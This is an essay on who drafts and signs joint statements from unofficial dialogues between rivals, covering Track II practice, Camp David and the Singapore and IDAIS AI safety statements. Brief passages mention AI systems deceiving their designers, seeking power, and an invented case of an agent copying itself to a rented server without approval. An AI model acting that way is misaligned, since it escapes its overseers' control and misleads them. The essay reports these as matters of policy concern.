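# Who writes the joint statements of unofficial dialogues between rival experts

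## What is a joint statement from an unofficial dialogue, and who takes part in making it?

A joint statement from an unofficial dialogue is a text that people from rival states or communities issue as a group after a meeting at which none of them spoke for a government. Practitioners call such a meeting a Track II dialogue. Influential people from the rival sides talk, usually in private, while a third party runs the discussion. Scientists from both blocs met this way during the Cold War at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, and leading AI researchers, including Chinese and Western ones, have done so since 2023 at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Readers of the resulting statements see a position and often a list of names, but not who wrote the first draft, who decided which objections to accept, or how much of the text each person had to agree with before their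 name was added.

### Talking without bargaining

Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) points out that the practice is older than its name. The name comes from Joseph Montville, who in 1980 was a Middle East specialist at the US State Department. At a meeting on US–Soviet relations at the Esalen Institute in California, the organisers asked everyone why they had come, and Montville answered that he did "Track One diplomacy" and the others were doing "Track Two". His fullest definition, which he reprints in *Track II Diplomacy*, describes people from adversary groups who look for ways to settle or manage their conflict in private, with no duty to "bargain for advantage". The definition also lists influencing public opinion among the aims, but doesn't explain how to combine that with privacy.

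Peter Jones, who has run Track II meetings, thinks it was a mistake to call them "diplomacy". He writes in *Canadian Government Executive* that diplomats represent a state, which people in Track II do not do and should not try to do. Track II participants come without instructions, unlike people in a back channel, whom governments send to talk quietly on their behalf. In a mixed form called Track 1.5, officials meet with outside experts on the understanding that the officials are there unofficially.

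The standard format for Track II is the problem-solving workshop, in which a third party helps the rivals analyse their conflict as a shared problem. John Burton, who founded a centre for the study of conflict in London, developed the method in the 1960s. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman sat on Burton's panel for a 1966 meeting about Cyprus, then spent about four decades applying the approach to Israelis and Palestinians. In Kelman's *Interactive Problem Solving* (2010), a typical one-time workshop brings together three to six people from each side and two to four from the third party for about two and a half days of joint meetings.

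Each side first describes the mood and the range of opinion at home. Each then sets out the needs and fears that any solution would have to address, and the other side has to summarise what it heard and accept corrections. Kelman discourages anyone from proposing solutions before this is done, because he wants proposals that answer both sides' needs at once. He lets the group discuss the political obstacles at home only after it has some ideas, since discussing them earlier tends to discourage new ideas. If time allows, the group finally considers ways to get around the obstacles.

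Kelman's ground rules protect this sequence. Participants speak to each other rather than to their constituencies, with no audience, publicity or record. They are not expected to agree. The workshop succeeds if they go home understanding the other side's position and their own priorities better, even without the outline of a peace treaty.

Not every organiser works this way. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, complains that the term "problem-solving workshop" now covers fundamentally different activities, from political analysis to something close to group therapy. Rouhana also notes that Burton originally aimed to reach a solution and pass it to decision makers, who in that model would have chosen the participants. The rule against expecting agreement therefore belongs to Kelman's version of the method, though many later organisers share it in spirit. For example, Guest,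 Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, advised organisers of meetings between US and Chinese AI experts to pursue "collaborative truth-seeking" instead of anything that felt like a negotiation.

### What a public text does to the conversation

If the group decides to publish something, every participant has to consider how each sentence will read to the audience at home, which Kelman had kept out of the room. The group also can't finish without agreeing, though nobody was supposed to expect agreement. A participant who wants one phrase may have to accept another in exchange. The participants are again negotiating, now over wording, but without the instructions from a capital that tell an official negotiator where to stop.

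Rouhana describes the pressure well, though he is writing about what participants say individually after they return. People who show understanding for the adversary risk being accused of siding with the enemy and may be marginalized in their own community. Some therefore repackage and qualify what they learned until it loses much of its force. The same fear very likely affects a paragraph that carries their names.

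Kelman once broke his rule on purpose, which provides a test of this. After the 1993 Oslo agreement, he and Nadim Rouhana organised a Joint Working Group of influential Israelis and Palestinians whose declared task was to write papers on the issues Oslo had left open. One of these papers, Ma'oz, Khatib and colleagues' *The Future Israeli-Palestinian Relationship* (1999), took more than two years. Its eight authors agreed on a two-state solution and on a Palestinian state consisting "in principle" of the West Bank and Gaza. They did not agree on the border itself, so the text records both positions, as diplomatic communiqués often do. The Palestinian members required the lines of June 4, 1967, and the Israeli members saw a need for modifications.

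The case shows that writing a text adds a stage of bargaining, even when the organiser is the person who wrote the rules against bargaining. It does not show that drafting ruins a dialogue. The group had discussed the subject at four plenary meetings before a subcommittee outlined the paper, so there was time for analysis first. And a commitment by Israelis and Palestinians to the same two-state premise was worth having in 1999.

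Kelman and Cohen had already argued in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* that the conditions that change participants' minds may conflict with the conditions for carrying the change into policy. Publishing a joint statement is part of that second step. Kelman's favourite example was the choice of participants. Serving officials can apply what they learn immediately but are too constrained to explore ideas, while outsiders can explore freely but nobody in government listens to them. He settled for people who had political influence but held no office at the time. Jones calls this the "autonomy dilemma" and sees no easy answer, only a duty to keep the discussion from becoming an exchange of official positions.

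### Who does what

Six roles go into a joint statement, and it helps to keep them apart even where one person holds several.

- The convener starts the dialogue, raises the money, invites the participants and sets the agenda.
- The facilitator runs the discussion in the room.
- The secretariat prepares papers, keeps the working draft and collects comments on it.
- The penholder controls the working draft and decides how the comments change it.
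- The participants attend and argue.
- The signatories put their names to the result.

The secretariat's work begins before the meeting. For example, participants in a July 2026 meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI received Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) in advance as a background guide. Such a paper can supply the facts and vocabulary with which the discussion starts. The secretariat and the penholder both handle the draft, but the penholder decides which changes to make. A secretary is therefore the penholder if they choose which comments to adopt, rather than only entering changes that a drafting committee has approved. Participants are not always signatories, since someone can attend throughout and decline to sign.

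In practice, one person may hold several of these roles. Kelman helped to organise the Joint Working Group, co-chaired it, sat on the three-person subcommittee that did much of the drafting, and edited the final paper. The Harvard programme he directed housed the project. He was therefore part of the convener, a facilitator and one of the penholders. His 2010 essay describes the third party's role as "strictly facilitative" and says that it does not generally propose solutions. Yet the third party had one seat on the drafting subcommittee, as did the Israelis and the Palestinians. The paper's introduction says that the whole group shaped the actual language, and there is no reason to doubt it. Still, it is hard for a drafter to choose words about borders or refugees without taking some view of the substance.

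Money and staff probably explain much of the overlap. According to its own history, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2003), Pugwash ran four offices with three full-time employees. An organisation of that size cannot assign a separate person to each role. The overlap can also come from how people understand the job. Guest and colleagues treat facilitators as a subset of the organisers, and they encourage facilitators to tell participants about technical findings and about policy measures that others have proposed. They add that participants should be able to shape the results meaningfully. This advice matters because the organisers could easily shape the results themselves. Organisations can also share a single role. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* names the Safe AI Forum, then a FAR.AI project, as host of the third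 IDAIS meeting, in partnership with the Berggruen Institute.

### Speaking for oneself, and not being quoted

Two conventions make it easier for people to attend. The first is individual capacity, which means that participants speak and sign for themselves and not for an employer or government. Pugwash calls this a basic rule, and the Joint Working Group printed it in the introduction to its paper. It allows participants to depart from the official line and their governments to disown what they say.

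Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants to have closer connections to their government, on average, than American ones. They warn that this may restrict what the Chinese participants can say and affect how others interpret them. Titles also complicate participants' unofficial status. FAR.AI's page for the *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists participants with their university posts and prizes, next to the statements each has signed. Readers still see a dean who signs as an individual as a dean, and his position draws more attention to the statement.

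The second convention is the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute where it originated. Under the institute's published wording, participants may use the information they receive, but they may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. People often forget that the rule covers the other participants as well as the speaker. According to a copy of the institute's guidance in the Ammonia Energy Association's *Chatham House Rule* (2024), nobody should circulate the list of participants outside the meeting, but organisers may name speakers when they advertise an event.

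A signed statement discloses much of what the Rule protects. It shows that the signatories took part and ties each of them to a set of opinions. If a workshop has five people on each side and all ten sign, the signatures are the attendance list. The statement doesn't show who proposed a sentence, who opposed it, or who gave way. But if outsiders learn from another source who attended, a missing signature is a clue to who dissented.

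How much anonymity matters depends on the conflict. In Kelman's early workshops, merely attending carried political risks for Israelis and Palestinians, and at times legal or physical ones. Later such meetings became almost routine, and most participants no longer minded if people knew they had attended. They still needed to know that nobody would quote them, to be able to try out ideas. But Guest and colleagues point out that participants can gain credibility from being seen to work on safety, and that a published account of a meeting may attract little attention if nobody knows who was there. They suggest that organisers might name some participants and keep the others confidential.

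### Who answers for the text

A group that wants to record its conclusions can choose among several forms, which differ mainly in who has to defend the words afterwards. In order, from the most personal responsibility to none:

1. In a text signed by name, each signatory answers for having endorsed it, as the eight members of the Joint Working Group did.
2. In a text adopted by consensus without signatures, the group answers as a body and no individual has to.
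3. In a chair's summary, the chair alone answers for the account, which binds no participant.
4. In a report issued by a secretariat or convener, the organisation or its named author answers, as in Chatham House's *The Palestinian Refugee Issue* (2014), which leaves the final responsibility for accuracy with the author.
5. If the group keeps its conclusions private, nobody answers in public, and the ideas travel only in what participants tell people at home.

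An organiser's report can still protect individual participants. The Saban Center at Brookings held an Israeli-Palestinian workshop in November 2002, and its published account attributed opinions only to the people who had presented papers.

### Three meanings of "consensus"

The word "consensus" appears in many joint statements and descriptions of them, and it can mean that everyone agrees, that nobody objects, or that most agree. If ten of twelve participants support a paragraph and the other two dislike it but keep quiet, there is consensus in the second and third senses but not the first. If one of the two objects, there is consensus only in the third sense. Which meaning the group uses determines how much power a single doubter has over the draft and how much a reader can infer from the finished text.

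According to the introduction to the Joint Working Group's paper, all the members supported its "general thrust", but their willingness to sign did not mean that they agreed with every word or with the precise formulation of every point. A reader can't safely assume that every member endorsed the wording, only that none objected to it strongly enough to refuse to sign.

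## How does a draft become a text that rivals will put their names to?

How strongly people object to a sentence depends partly on when they first see it and what the penholder asks them about it. Someone who would have fought a phrase on the first morning may accept it on the last afternoon, when many participants have flights to catch. Unofficial dialogues seldom publish their drafting rules, so the clearest accounts of the separate stages come from official bodies, which have to write their procedures down. The comparison is limited because government delegates have staff to read the drafts, which professors at Track II meetings usually lack.

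### Before the meeting

Drafting usually starts with the convener or the penholder speaking to participants one at a time to learn the reasons behind their positions. Suppose a participant rejects any mention of verification. She may fear foreign inspectors in her laboratory, or she may think that the technology doesn't work yet. The penholder can address either concern, but each needs different wording.

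The next step is a written draft, which can be as little as a list of headings. *Overview of the One-Text Procedure*, a 2002 training handout by the consultancy Vantage Partners that circulates under OpenHIE's name, suggests empty headings and blanks in place of figures, so that nobody mistakes the draft for a proposal. Even a bare heading influences the text, because it is easier to fill in a section called "Verification" than to argue on the second day that the text needs one. A full first draft settles much more, including the order of topics and the vocabulary. A group that has two days and wants to publish several pages almost has to start from a full draft.

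### During the meeting

Because twenty people can't write a sentence together, the group discusses what the statement should contain, and a drafting group of perhaps three to five, often with someone from each side, then writes it overnight. The full group reads the draft together on a screen. It may go paragraph by paragraph, or line by line, as governments do with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

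CND Blog's *Committee of the Whole (CoW) Thursday afternoon* (2026) is a live record of delegates going over a draft at UN talks on drug policy. The chair reminded them that they had had the text for two days and asked whether the wording would "carry the room's consensus". The United States refused the text on the screen and insisted on its own insertion. The chair noted the lack of consensus and sent the text on to the next day's plenary. An unofficial group has no higher body to settle a disputed sentence, so it must rewrite the sentence, drop it or lose a signatory.

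Drafters put square brackets around words that some participants do not accept, which lets the group move on without anyone conceding. They may also list alternatives, including leaving the sentence out. Sengupta (2023) reported in *COP28* that negotiators at the COP28 climate talks had a very long draft with "no-text" options at many points, and that organisers asked them for "surgical edits". Participants may also bracket a phrase they could accept so that they can trade it later. Somebody has to remove every bracket before publication, so the hard choices tend to come at the end.

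A chair can get a draft approved faster by asking "Can you live with this paragraph?" instead of "Do you agree with this paragraph?" If twelve participants would each prefer to change one word, the chair will get twelve amendments by asking whether they agree, but perhaps only one will speak up if asked whether they can live with the text. This lower bar is more practical for a group of rivals, and most long texts would never appear without it. But the resulting consensus means only that nobody objects.

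### After the meeting

The secretariat then circulates the draft for written comments. Participants can now show it to people who were not at the meeting, such as a colleague, a university press office or an official they know, so new objections may come up.

The secretariat can end the comments by setting a deadline after which it treats silence as assent, which diplomats call a silence procedure. Under the United Nations' *Procedure for decision via silence procedure* (2020), which the General Assembly used during the pandemic, a letter with the draft attached gives the exact deadline for objections. Member states had at least 72 hours, according to IISD's *UN Bodies Formalize Silence Procedure for Decision Making During Pandemic*. If one of them objected, the Assembly's president told all the others and could return the draft to its sponsors with the objection. When nobody objected to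 the Council of the EU's *Draft strategy paper on Institutional provisions* (2024), the Council's secretariat told delegations in a short attached notice that the paper was "deemed as agreed".

One objection can delay a text for months. The International Seabed Authority (2023) reports that one of its commissions discussed draft guidelines on environmental impact statements at three online meetings in July 2020. On 28 July the chair put the draft under a silence procedure, in which a text is adopted unless a member objects. Two days later one member asked for more work on the text, and the commission did not adopt it until 1 April 2021. This was the only objection the commission received under the procedure, which may mean that the other drafts were ready or that members were reluctant to be the one who objected.

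Silence is weaker evidence of assent in a Track II dialogue than in official diplomacy, because a foreign ministry that lets a deadline pass has probably made a decision, while a busy scientist may not have opened the email. If a text lists people by name, the secretariat therefore has good reason to ask each of them for explicit approval.

Translation can reopen points that seemed settled. For example, the English text of Security Council Resolution 242, adopted after the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, calls for Israeli withdrawal "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French has "des territoires", which can also mean "from *the* territories", and governments have argued ever since about whether the resolution means all of them. The UN procedure normally requires the draft in all official languages when the letter goes out, so that delegates can judge the versions together.

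Once the versions match, the secretariat freezes the text, collects the final approvals and releases it on an agreed date. A careful secretariat also gets approval for the title and the press release, since many readers will see only those.

### The single-text procedure

Most of these stages still allow every side to propose its own wording. The single-text procedure takes that away. A third party writes the draft, and the sides may only criticise it. Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, made the method well known, and the appendix to Fisher (1992), in *Coping with Conflict*, gives mediators eight steps:

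1. Meet each side and explore the interests behind its position.
2. Write a first draft, mark it as a draft and leave blanks. The more sensitive the conflict, the less complete it should be.
3. Show it to each side and ask what is wrong with it. Explain that nobody can accept or reject any part yet, because nobody is proposing it. Avoid asking for a specific solution, and promise nothing about the next version.
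4. Keep the only copy. People who have their own copy will amend it to suit themselves and then defend their amendments.
5. Write a second draft that meets more of the interests on both sides.
6. Ask for criticism again, with the same rule against accepting anything.
7. Repeat until time runs out or further improvement seems unlikely.
8. Present the final text, allow no changes, and ask each side for a yes or a no.

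Andrew Clarkson, who wrote the explanation that accompanies the steps, starts with a problem in ordinary bargaining. If someone asks a negotiator "Will you accept this today?", it is often sensible to say no, because the other side has not committed itself and a better offer may come tomorrow. Asking for criticism removes this reason to hold back. People enjoy criticising, and to explain what is wrong with a draft they have to reveal what they care about. They also concede nothing, since the draft belongs to neither side. At the end, both sides compare one finished text with no agreement, and neither has to concede first. The method also suits large groups, because fifty parties can all criticise one draft but can't usefully discuss fifty proposals.

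The same features give the drafter a great deal of power. OpenHIE's handout says the procedure places "all drafting authority" in the hands of one person or team. If the drafter meets the sides separately, only the drafter knows how strongly each of them objected to what. The drafter also decides when the text can't get any better. In a bitter conflict, the handout advises, the drafter may begin without explaining the method or asking anyone's permission. In its teaching case, an energy company's own manager does this in a dispute over a pipeline route. He first briefs an ally, who then shows the others how to criticise without proposing changes. After eight drafts almost everyone accepts the text. The handout treats this as a success, although it recommends drafters with no direct stake in the decision and the manager plainly has one.

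A drafter can favor one side and still produce a text that both would accept. Suppose that two sides rate possible texts from 0 to 10, and that each rates having no statement at 4. One text scores 9 for the first side and 5 for the second, another scores 7 for both, and a third scores 5 for the first and 9 for the second. Both sides would accept any of the three, so the drafter picks which one they get. A drafter who ignores serious complaints will have the text rejected, so the rounds of criticism limit this power, but they don't remove it.

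In talks between two governments, either can block an agreement by rejecting the final draft, but the convener of a Track II dialogue may be able to publish a signed statement without a participant who refuses. How much that participant can demand depends on how badly the convener wants their name on it.

### Camp David, 1978

Fisher's example is the thirteen-day summit that President Jimmy Carter held with Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. It was an official negotiation, but its drafts survive, so it illustrates the method better than any Track II case.

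Carter began with direct talks between Sadat and Begin, not with a single text. *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* (Wright, 2019) reports that he expected to be a facilitator who would help the two leaders understand each other, and that he lost this illusion within minutes of their first joint meeting. Hermann Eilts, the American ambassador to Egypt, told the oral-history archive ADST that he had warned Carter to bring the two together only for social events. Carter instead asked Sadat to read out Egypt's proposal, and Sadat read it in a monotone while Begin chafed. After the third day the leaders stopped negotiating face to face. Carter became the go-between, and American drafts replaced the rival proposals.

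Two groups of Americans worked on the Camp David drafts. The US State Department Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* describes a political team around Carter and a group of experts under Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, who supplied "draft formulations to bridge the differences". One of the experts, Harold Saunders, wrote a version on 9 September, *A Framework for Peace in the Middle East Agreed at Camp David*. It looks much as Fisher recommends. The closing date of the summit is blank, and half a page on the West Bank and Gaza is missing, with a typed note that more will follow. Carter wrote his own draft on the Sinai, the Egyptian territory that Israel occupied. In the version in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations*, he changed "six" to "three" for the earliest month by which Israeli forces would complete a first withdrawal.

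Fisher counts twenty-three drafts. William Quandt, one of the experts, recalls "some twenty versions" in The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40*, but he means only the broader of the two agreements, on the Palestinians and a wider peace. Carter spent most of his time on the other, between Egypt and Israel. The two counts may therefore cover different documents, so the evidence doesn't support a figure more precise than "about twenty drafts".

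It is hard to know how much of the result came from the procedure. Strieff's *President and Peacemaker* also attributes the summit's success partly to a news blackout, with one American spokesman for all three delegations. This kept Begin and Sadat from having to defend each day's position at home. Carter also had leverage that no Track II penholder has. The Israeli foreign minister, Moshe Dayan, recalled a threat to tell Congress that Israel had blocked an agreement.

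Reaching agreement also meant weakening the text. Early drafts would have based any agreement on each front on peace in return for withdrawal. Begin got this weakened to a formula that made Resolution 242 a basis for negotiations, but not necessarily for their outcome. Quandt says the difference may sound small, but for Begin it meant that he had never promised to return the West Bank to anyone.

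An unclear phrase about Israeli settlements did more immediate damage. Saunders' draft would have stopped new settlements "during these negotiations", and Vance bracketed the phrase on his copy. It was ambiguous because the draft provided for talks between Egypt and Israel and for separate talks on the West Bank and Gaza. The Americans later believed that Begin had promised a freeze until the talks on Palestinian autonomy ended. Begin held that he had promised one only for the talks with Egypt, which were supposed to take three months. He put this in a letter, Carter rejected it, and an argument over Jerusalem then took up the last day. Begin sent the same letter again the day after the signing. According to Strieff, Carter later called the failure to clarify this the most serious omission in the accords.

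### The Singapore Consensus

The best-documented AI case is a list of research priorities that scientists and officials have twice agreed on in Singapore. The rules were looser than Fisher's because everyone received the draft and could send in comments, but there was still a single text controlled by a small group.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a consultation draft from an eight-member planning committee, which included researchers from Berkeley, Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Montreal institute Mila. Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues report that the draft combined proposals from existing reports and research agendas. All participants received it, and the writers revised it over several rounds in response to written and spoken comments. More than 100 people from 11 countries met on 26 April, and the report is dated just twelve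 days later, 8 May, so much of the consultation probably took place before or during the meeting.

The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, started from an existing text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes itself as an update of the 2025 version. The draft again went through several rounds of comment, with a steering committee of fourteen and all the participants reviewing it. The committee included Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab, Yoshua Bengio of Mila and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The meeting had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and the report appeared in July.

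The report also names its writers, which is unusual. The three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. Four other writing coordinators came from Concordia AI, the Future of Life Institute and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The same three organisations staffed the secretariat. The contributors took part in their individual capacities, but several were serving officials, so the exchange was closer to Track 1.5 than to Track II.

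The published account doesn't explain how the writers chose between conflicting comments or define the "broad consensus" they set out to capture. The people on the long list contributed to the report but did not sign it, so it would be wrong to quote it as the view of any one of them.

The subject made agreement easier, because two people who disagree completely about export controls can both want better tests for dangerous capabilities. Both reports cover technical research and exclude research on policy, and both point to areas in which competitors lose little by cooperating, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information. The 2026 report adds a chapter that sorts the research by policy area, which opens with the statement that the consensus is "not a policy document". Because its subject was easier to agree on, the Singapore Consensus is limited evidence that this process could produce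 a text on what governments should forbid.

Some of the wording grew stronger even as more people commented. In 2025 Tegmark and colleagues wrote that the science of trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks", which hardly anyone could dispute. A year later this became "does not adequately cover some severe risks". Risk thresholds went from "useful markers for further intervention" to "early warnings or red lines". Casper and Mindermann point to a year of growing misuse and more capable AI agents, which probably explains the change better than the drafting procedure does. An agreed text also gives the next group a starting point, so its members can argue about what has changed since without renegotiating every sentence.

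### How drafters repair a disputed sentence

When someone can't accept a sentence, the penholder has a small set of standard repairs:

- **Narrow the scope.** Beside a clause in Saunders' draft about the withdrawal of all Israeli forces and settlements, Vance wrote "from Sinai". With those two words the clause would no longer touch the West Bank.
- **Weaken the verb.** "Must" becomes "should", or "ban" becomes "discourage". In the same draft the parties had "discussed" security arrangements, which commits them to nothing.
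- **Add a footnote or a side document.** The Singapore writers put a note under their glossary to explain that the definitions apply only within the report. At Camp David the leaders set out their incompatible positions on Jerusalem in separate letters.
- **Use a more general noun.** Participants at Camp David later told the Center for Israel Education that they chose "modalities" for a future arrangement that they couldn't define in more tangible terms. They called this "constructive ambiguity".
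- **Leave it out.** The final Camp David text refers to the principles of Resolution 242 but does not list withdrawal as one of them.

Very small words can have the same effect. In United Nations talks on a treaty for the high seas, delegates were trying to settle what the treaty would cover. They generally supported referring to marine genetic resources "of" international waters instead of resources "originating from" those waters.

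A vague phrase can mislead people more than an omission, even though omission looks like the most drastic of these repairs. Quandt now thinks the Americans should have admitted that they had no credible plan beyond peace between Egypt and Israel. They could have put one sentence in the preamble committing to wider talks later. Instead they spent a lot of time and energy trying to persuade Arab audiences that there was more in an unclear text than those audiences could see.

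### An invented example: one sentence in four drafts

In an invented case, scientists from rival states want to say something about AI systems that copy themselves to other computers, where their operators might not be able to shut them down.

| Draft | Sentence | Objection that the change answers | Meaning lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States must ban AI systems that can copy themselves to other computers. | | |
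| 2 | States must ban AI systems from copying themselves to other computers without human approval. | A developer says that many ordinary coding agents could copy their own files if they tried, so draft 1 would ban them all. | A limit on what a system is able to do, which testers could check before release. |
| 3 | AI systems should not copy themselves to other computers without human approval. | Two participants who advise their governments say that they can't sign a demand for a particular law. | The call for a law, and any mention of who has to act. |
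| 4 | AI systems should not copy themselves to other computers without appropriate human oversight. | An engineer says that cloud services start extra copies automatically when demand rises, and no person approves each one. | A test with a yes-or-no answer. |

Suppose an agent copies itself to a rented server one night to finish a job. Nobody approved this, but the company keeps an automatic log, and an engineer reads it the next morning. Under draft 1, the state should already have banned the agent. Under draft 2, the copying should be illegal. Under draft 3, the copying should not have happened, but nobody in particular has a duty to prevent it. Under draft 4, the company can argue that the log was appropriate oversight, and the wording doesn't rule that out.

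Draft 2 is arguably better than draft 1, because the developer was right and a ban on most coding agents would not have been adopted. Draft 3 is much weaker, but the two advisers probably could not have signed it otherwise, and the group may reasonably prefer a weaker sentence with their names to a stronger one without them.

The penholder gave up more in Draft 4 than the objection required. The engineer was worried about routine copies that a company sets up in advance. The penholder could have met that objection and kept the test by keeping "without human approval" and adding "which an operator may give in advance for routine copies".

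A penholder might avoid the longer version because it raises new questions, such as what counts as routine, and has to keep its meaning in translation. In Chinese, for instance, one common word for approval, *pizhun*, suggests permission from an authority, while another, *tongyi*, is closer to plain consent, so the two sides could start arguing about who gives the approval. "Appropriate human oversight" avoids these problems, and everyone can probably accept it if the chair asks late on the last evening.

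## What do the records show about who wrote the IDAIS statements?

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have produced a statement at each of their five meetings, but their public accounts don't name who drafted the statements. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, named its lead writers. The evidence for IDAIS consists of press releases, lists of signatories, some news coverage and differences between versions of the same text.

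Yoshua Bengio of Mila in Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first meeting. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, published by the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped to develop it and later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI and had become independent by the time FAR.AI published *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025).

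### Five meetings and what they asked for

The organisers' record of the first four meetings, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, dates the Oxford meeting to 31 October 2023, but that is the press release's date. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, gives 18–20 October. This fits the release, according to which the group had met earlier that month.

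| Meeting | Hosts | Central demand | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford (Ditchley Park), 18–20 October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Register powerful models and define red lines | 19 |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Beijing Academy of AI | Five red lines | 24 |
| Venice, three days within 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Treat AI safety as a global public good | 31 |
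| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Keep AI systems from deceiving people and escaping control | 32 |
| London (Royal Society), 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others |

CHAI, the Berkeley centre that Russell founded, published the Oxford text in its release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories of the text wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability and to require independent audits of the most advanced ones. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

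In Venice the group moved on to institutions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body for national safety authorities, with emergency plans and a register of models. Before deploying one of the most capable models, its developer would have to present a "safety case", a detailed argument that the model is safe. The signatories asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities.

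The London statement is mainly about people who misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in Chinese and English. The signatories warned that, on current trends, non-state actors with "minimal capacity" would acquire some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They asked for tests before release, restricted access to the most dangerous models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. They also said the US and China had a particular responsibility for coordination.

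### What happened to the red lines

The Oxford signatories asked for "clear red lines" that would force the immediate shutdown of any AI system that crossed one, together with all its copies. They did not say what the lines were. Five months later the Beijing group did, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

1. No AI system should be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. This covers exact copies and also new systems of similar or greater ability.
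2. No AI system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

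The first, fourth and fifth lines prohibit a system from having the ability in question, so testers could look for it before release. The second line restricts only what a system does. Drafters add words like "unduly" and "substantially" to meet objections, though these could equally have been in the first draft.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), summarised the Beijing red lines as a ban on developing systems that *can* seek power, among other things, which is broader than a rule against power-seeking actions. When Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, reprinted the Venice recommendations in its magazine Noema, he added almost the same summary in square brackets to explain the Beijing red lines. Readers who learned of the red lines there saw a publicist's wording instead of the text the scientists had signed.

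The Beijing signatories promised to "build on this list" of red lines at future dialogues. Under the Venice statement, developers would have to show their national authorities that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing, and early-warning thresholds would show when a model was getting close. The group did not add a sixth red line, and it said that scientists still needed more consensus on what the lines should be.

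In Shanghai the group called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. According to the organisers' summary, the statement concentrates on deception and loss of control. In Beijing the group had sought to prohibit deception in advance, but sixteen months later the signatories said that some existing systems already had the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

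The London statement does not use the phrase "red lines". It instead proposes that governments and developers set "capability thresholds" for cyberattacks, with testing and a delayed release for any model that reaches one. It still covers weapons and cyberattacks, but the attackers are now people using AI, whereas the Beijing statement's red line on cyberattacks concerned AI systems acting alone. The London statement drops self-copying and power seeking, and it mentions loss of control only near the end, as one of the future risks.

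The London text doesn't explain the change. It may follow from the meeting's subject, attacks on society. The technology had also advanced. The signatories said that frontier systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and it is hard to rule out an ability that models already have. Either way, the group did not repeat the Beijing list in every new statement.

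### Who signed, and when they saw the text

People from the host organisations sign these statements. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, and Heide signed in Oxford, where Heide was also the press contact. In Beijing they signed alongside three leaders of the Beijing Academy of AI. In Venice six of the 31 signatories came from the organising side: four from the Safe AI Forum, Gleave, and Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute. In Shanghai eight of the 32 did, counting Yao, dean of the Qi Zhi Institute. The signatures don't prove that any of the eight wrote any of the text, but they do show that the organisers took a position on the substance, which Kelman would have called unusual for a third party.

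Some signatories seem to have had little to do with the first version of the text. In Venice, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the group developed the statement in the first half of the event and presented it to policy experts who joined for the second half. Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) names three people who took part in the second day's discussions, all of whom signed the statement: the former Irish president Mary Robinson, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, and Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs a European committee on AI standards.

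Four others took part remotely. The Safe AI Forum names the former diplomat Fu Ying, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and The New York Times' *A.I. Pioneers Call for Protections Against ‘Catastrophic Risks’* names Geoffrey Hinton. So at least seven of the 31 signatories either arrived after the drafting had begun or did not attend in person. They may still have sent careful comments, since the statement came out about a week after the meeting. But the list doesn't show which signatories argued over the safety case and which accepted a nearly finished text.

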